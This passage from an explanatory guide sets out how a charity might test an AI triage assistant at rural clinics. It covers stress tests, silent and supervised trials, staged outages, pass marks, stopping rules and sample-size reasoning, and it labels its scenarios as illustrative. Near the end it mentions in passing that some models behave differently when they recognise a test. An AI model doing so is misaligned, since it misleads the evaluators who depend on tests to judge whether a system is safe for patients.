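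### Step 3: Stress each condition alone, then in combination

The charity now tests in an office, using made-up patients and deliberately worsened conditions. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to make failures happen sooner: use the system more heavily, give it worse inputs, or make its surroundings harsher. The test also has to last long enough. The Banjul concentrators would have passed a ten-minute test, and an hour with a tablet wouldn't show whether its battery lasts a working day.

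If testers leave out the blood-oxygen reading for a child who is breathing fast and the assistant confidently advises treatment at the clinic, the developer can fix this before deployment by making the assistant ask for the reading or decline to judge.

Some failures need two bad conditions at once. When replies are slow and the waiting room is full, the nurse calls the next patient before the advice arrives, but she reads the advice if only one of these is true. Six conditions that can each be good or bad have 64 combinations, which is a lot to test, but six well-chosen runs can cover every combination of any two conditions. If a run fails, the testers need more runs to find which pair caused it, and they can still miss a failure that takes three conditions.

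At Penda in Nairobi, this kind of testing caught one fault in AI Consult but missed another. Korom and colleagues report that when a clinician dismissed a red alert, the system checked the notes they were still typing, which could set off one alert after another. Engineers removed this loop before launch. The testing did not reveal that the system responded slowly under heavy use.

### Step 4: Run a silent trial

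In a **silent trial**, the system runs on live cases at the site, but staff can't see its output. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) recommend freezing the system so that nobody changes it during the trial, and measuring how many eligible cases it picks up, how many it completes, how often it fails and how long it takes. Tests on old records can't measure these well, and the records may contain information that wasn't available when the system would have had to decide.

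This method suits some questions very well, such as how long a patient will stay in hospital, because every patient eventually leaves and the actual length of stay becomes known. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* followed 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London over six months in 2024 and compared a hidden model's predictions with the actual lengths of stay.

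Triage is harder to test. If the assistant would have kept a patient at the clinic and the patient goes home, nobody learns whether that was safe unless the charity phones or visits, so it has to do this for a sample of these patients. In the invented trial, the clinic sees 800 patients in 20 working days. Of these, 24 turn out to be emergencies, and the assistant flags all 24.

A trial of a triage assistant also can't be completely silent. Imaging software can be tested on X-rays that already exist, but this clinic keeps paper notes, so someone other than the nurse has to type them in. The trial therefore can't show whether the nurse would type during a visit. Nor can the assistant ask the patient follow-up questions during the trial.

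Silent trials are becoming more common. Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries, and they have used their own software to run trials of a lung-cancer model at three institutions. *Artificial intelligence in context* lists other uses for silent trials, such as choosing risk thresholds and testing how a system fits the workflow. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British team used its findings to choose settings and prepare safety documents. *AI as an intervention* presents a silent trial as a useful check before a much more expensive randomized trial.

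This shows that silent trials are practical and that hospitals learn from them, but not that patients do better as a result, because no one seems to have compared hospitals that ran a silent trial with hospitals that skipped it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies of medical AI after the development stage and included only 18. Direct evidence from live use was scarce, came mostly from rich countries and leaned towards radiology. A rural clinic would be relying on evidence from places quite unlike it, which is the kind of mismatch silent trials are meant to detect.

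### Step 5: Run a supervised trial with ordinary staff

The nurse now sees the assistant's advice, but only after writing down her own decision, so that the charity can count how often the advice changes her mind and judge whether each change was an improvement. A doctor reviews by phone any case where the assistant recommends less urgent care than the nurse did.

The staff who test the system should be the people who will use it later, not just the person who requested it. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real use, recommends recruiting a varied sample, such as teachers from different schools and with different amounts of experience for a school product.

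Penda learned from its clinicians about two design problems that no benchmark would have revealed. It first considered running AI Consult only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. An early version also displayed nothing when it found no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Showing a green tick in those cases fixed this.

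This step has the best evidence of the seven, though it is still indirect. AI Consult seemed to help more after Penda watched its clinicians at work, but the company changed several things at once, and the later randomized trial was inconclusive.

The most developed public programme of this kind is Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) has three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm what a system can do, red teaming has people try to break it, and field testing has people use it normally. *Reality Check* (2025) argues for field testing on the grounds that evaluators should study how people and a system behave together, as well as whether the answers are right.

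*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot with seven applications from five organizations. The same application could score differently at different levels of testing. In example scores published by NIST (2025), where 10 is the highest risk, an app meant to avoid television spoilers scored 2.3 on the fixed prompts and 4.3 in field testing. A meal planner scored 6.3 on the fixed prompts and 2.8 in field testing. Its fixed prompts may have been harsher than what most people ask, since one was a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better".

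Each of the three example applications gets an overall score equal to the worst of its three levels. This is sensible because a single fatal gap should outweigh several small ones. But the pilot is weak evidence about the applications. *Branching Out* (2025) reports that it had only 19 field testers and that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. The pilot also didn't follow anyone to see whether this kind of testing leads to better results in use.

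### Step 6: Stage a breakdown and time the recovery

The charity unplugs the router without warning on a quiet afternoon, again using made-up patients. It times how long the nurse takes to notice and then to switch to the paper guidelines, and how long the connection takes to return. It repeats the test on a day when the most experienced nurse is away.

A second test simulates a silent failure, in which the assistant advises every made-up patient to stay at the clinic. If the nurse notices the dead connection within two minutes but still hasn't questioned the repeated advice after 30 patients, the clinic needs a routine check, much as a concentrator needs a purity indicator. Each morning the nurse could enter three standard cases with known answers, including at least one emergency. This would expose a major failure within a day, but not a slight decline.

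If several clinics share one technician or helpline, the charity should break the connection at all of them at once. Testing only one clinic would make the helpline look excellent, just as testing only one car would have made Waymo's remote assistance look excellent.

Pan and colleagues recommend checking, before a fault happens in use, that people can detect, contain and recover from it. This is standard engineering advice and probably right, but they offer no evidence that it improves outcomes for AI systems. The check does directly give the charity a measured recovery time instead of a guess.

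### Step 7: Set pass marks and stopping rules

The charity has to write these down before the nurse sees any advice, because people who have spent months on a project tend to find reasons to continue. The pass marks can follow the tiered tests that researchers developed for handpumps, with each tier stricter than the last:

| Tier | Pass mark | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Works today | Gives advice in 95% of visits | 96% |
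| Works in time | Advice arrives before the patient leaves in 90% of visits | 82%, after coaching |
| Works all year | Loses at most one working day a month | Unknown until the rainy season |
| Is safe | Flags at least 95% of emergencies | 24 of 24, but too few to be sure |
| Helps patients | More emergency patients reach hospital the same day | Unknown |

The clinic passes the first tier and fails the second. The charity could pay for a better connection or switch to a model that runs on the tablet. If it switches, it has to repeat much of the testing, because a smaller model on different hardware is in effect a new system. Existing evidence may not help much. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) tests a maternal-health assistant of this type on fixed questions and simulated conversations, without patients. Its main comparison of retrieval methods covers only the 74 of 150 questions that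 met its requirements for retrieval and completion, and a clinic would also want results for the other 76.

Stopping rules cover what happens during the supervised trial. A missed emergency is worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital, so each needs its own limit, whereas *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* notes that benchmarks usually treat all errors alike. Any miss should lead to a review of that case. The charity also needs a rule for pausing the whole trial, and this involves a trade-off:

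| True share of emergencies missed | Chance of pausing if the limit is 2 misses in the first 20 | Chance of pausing if the limit is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (acceptable) | 26% | 8% |
| 20% (dangerous) | 93% | 79% |

A limit of three may be reasonable if a doctor is on the phone to catch the misses. Otherwise, the charity should choose two and accept more false alarms. Someone also needs the authority to stop the trial, preferably a district health official rather than the person who raised the money. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was more useful when it was paired with a way to correct the problem.

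### How many days and clinics are enough?

Suppose the assistant runs for 60 days without a failure. If it has the same chance *p* of failing each day and the days are independent, the chance of 60 good days in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049

A system that fails on about one day in 20 could still complete a 60-day trial without a failure. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free days gives roughly the highest daily failure rate that is still plausible, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 days without a failure.

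By the same calculation, even if the assistant flags all 24 emergencies, its miss rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, it would have to flag 59 emergencies in a row, which would take about 49 working days at this clinic.

Days at the same clinic aren't really independent, because they share a power line, a nurse and a router. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of days. If *m* is the number of days at each clinic and ρ is the correlation between two days at the same clinic, the number of independent days is roughly:

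total days / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

With a modest correlation of 0.1, 60 days without a failure support very different claims about clinics in general:

| Trial | Roughly equivalent independent days | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 clinics for 1 day each | 60 | 5% |
| 6 clinics for 10 days each | 32 | 9% |
| 1 clinic for 60 days | 9 | 29% |

The amount of broken equipment in Ethiopia's Amhara region varied widely between hospitals, as did the sepsis model's scores within one American network. This variation suggests spreading the testing days across several sites.

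Agweyu and colleagues estimated the effect of AI Consult separately at each of 16 clinics, and 14 of the estimates favoured the tool. But each clinic had few treatment failures, so the variation between clinics is uncertain. If the variation is at the top of its plausible range, the odds of treatment failure could be 80% lower with the tool at some clinics and nearly three times as high at others. All 16 clinics also belonged to one urban company, so we can't tell from them how much a rural clinic would differ.

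A charity with 50 clinics can't run a full trial in each. If one clinic in five has a fatal mismatch, a trial at one clinic chosen at random will miss the problem 80% of the time, and it takes 14 clinics to have a 95% chance of including one. It is much cheaper to measure power supply, connectivity and ambulance access at all 50, then hold full trials at the few with the worst conditions. Those trials are a good way to find out how the system fails, but their results shouldn't be used to estimate how it would perform at the average clinic.

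### How to show that the procedure predicts failure

The procedure may find many problems and still be bad at predicting which deployments fail. To find out, the charity has to record a forecast before each launch, such as a 30% chance that after six months the nurses will be using the assistant in fewer than half of visits. Someone outside the project keeps the forecast and later compares it with what happened.

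The **Brier score** measures how accurate such forecasts are. It is the average, over all deployments, of the squared difference between the forecast probability of failure and the outcome, which is 1 if the deployment failed and 0 if it worked. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

If 40% of deployments fail, a forecaster who knows only that, and gives 40% every time, scores:

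0.4 × (0.4 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.144 + 0.096 = 0.24

A mismatch assessment has to beat this. It also has to beat a forecast from benchmark scores, because those are already available and need no site visit. In this invented comparison, 40 of 100 deployments fail:

| Forecast based on | Forecasts and outcomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% for all 100, of which 40 fail | 0.24 |
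| Benchmark scores | 50% for 50, of which 25 fail; 30% for 50, of which 15 fail | 0.23 |
| Mismatch assessment | 70% for 40, of which 28 fail; 20% for 60, of which 12 fail | 0.18 |

Even with an improvement this large, a study would need about 100 deployments to have an 80% chance of showing that the assessment beats the base rate. With ten, luck could easily hide a real improvement or make it look as if there were one. The 40% is only an illustration, since nobody has a reliable failure rate for AI deployments.

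The charity could also compare the assessment with the guesses of a nurse who knows the clinic. If her guesses score as well, the charity can do without the loggers.

If the assessment results are bad enough, the charity cancels the launch and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Making smaller forecasts along the way partly solves this problem. For example, after measuring the connection, the charity could predict how often advice will arrive late during the silent trial. It could check that prediction within weeks, even at clinics where the assistant never goes live. The charity should make the final forecast after the last repairs, so that it describes the system the clinic will use.

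### Cost, general-purpose models and changing conditions

The most practical objection to testing is its cost. If installing a system costs $20,000 per clinic and 40% of installations fail, the average loss is $8,000 per clinic. Testing that costs $1,500 per clinic and prevents a quarter of the failures saves $2,000, which is more than it costs. If installation costs only $2,000, the same testing saves $200 and isn't worth the money unless a failure could hurt someone, as it could with a triage assistant.

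The order of the steps also saves money, because a charity that finds no ambulance in the second step can stop there. Shared software could make silent trials cheaper, though Campanella and colleagues have not yet measured how much work their software saves. Each hospital also still has to connect the software to its own records.

No affordable trial can rule out rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Only monitoring across many clinics after deployment could detect such differences.

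General-purpose models seem to be used in too many settings for testers to visit them all. The US Department of Defense (2025) accepts in a guidebook for testers that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. ARIA uses stand-in tasks, such as withholding the ending of a television series to represent withholding private or dangerous information. These tasks may reveal a general habit of the model, but they can't show anything about local conditions, such as a clinic's router.

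A better answer is for the developer to test the model and for whoever installs it to test the installation. The charity then has to visit only its own clinics, not every place where people use the model. NIST has started to support this approach. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which NIST released as a draft in August, sets out a four-stage method that organizations can use to build their own assessments, and in September NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. Dividing the work this way isn't possible for a public chatbot, because nobody installs it in a particular place. In that case the developer can only sample different kinds of users, and will miss some.

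Some models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which is another reason to include live cases that look like ordinary work.

Test results go out of date when the clinic or the model changes, but a full repeat is rarely necessary. After a model update, the charity can rerun the stress tests and run the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks. When a trained nurse leaves, her replacement needs to go through the same training and staged breakdown. The loggers can stay on the socket and the router through the rainy season to show whether the clinic passes the third tier.
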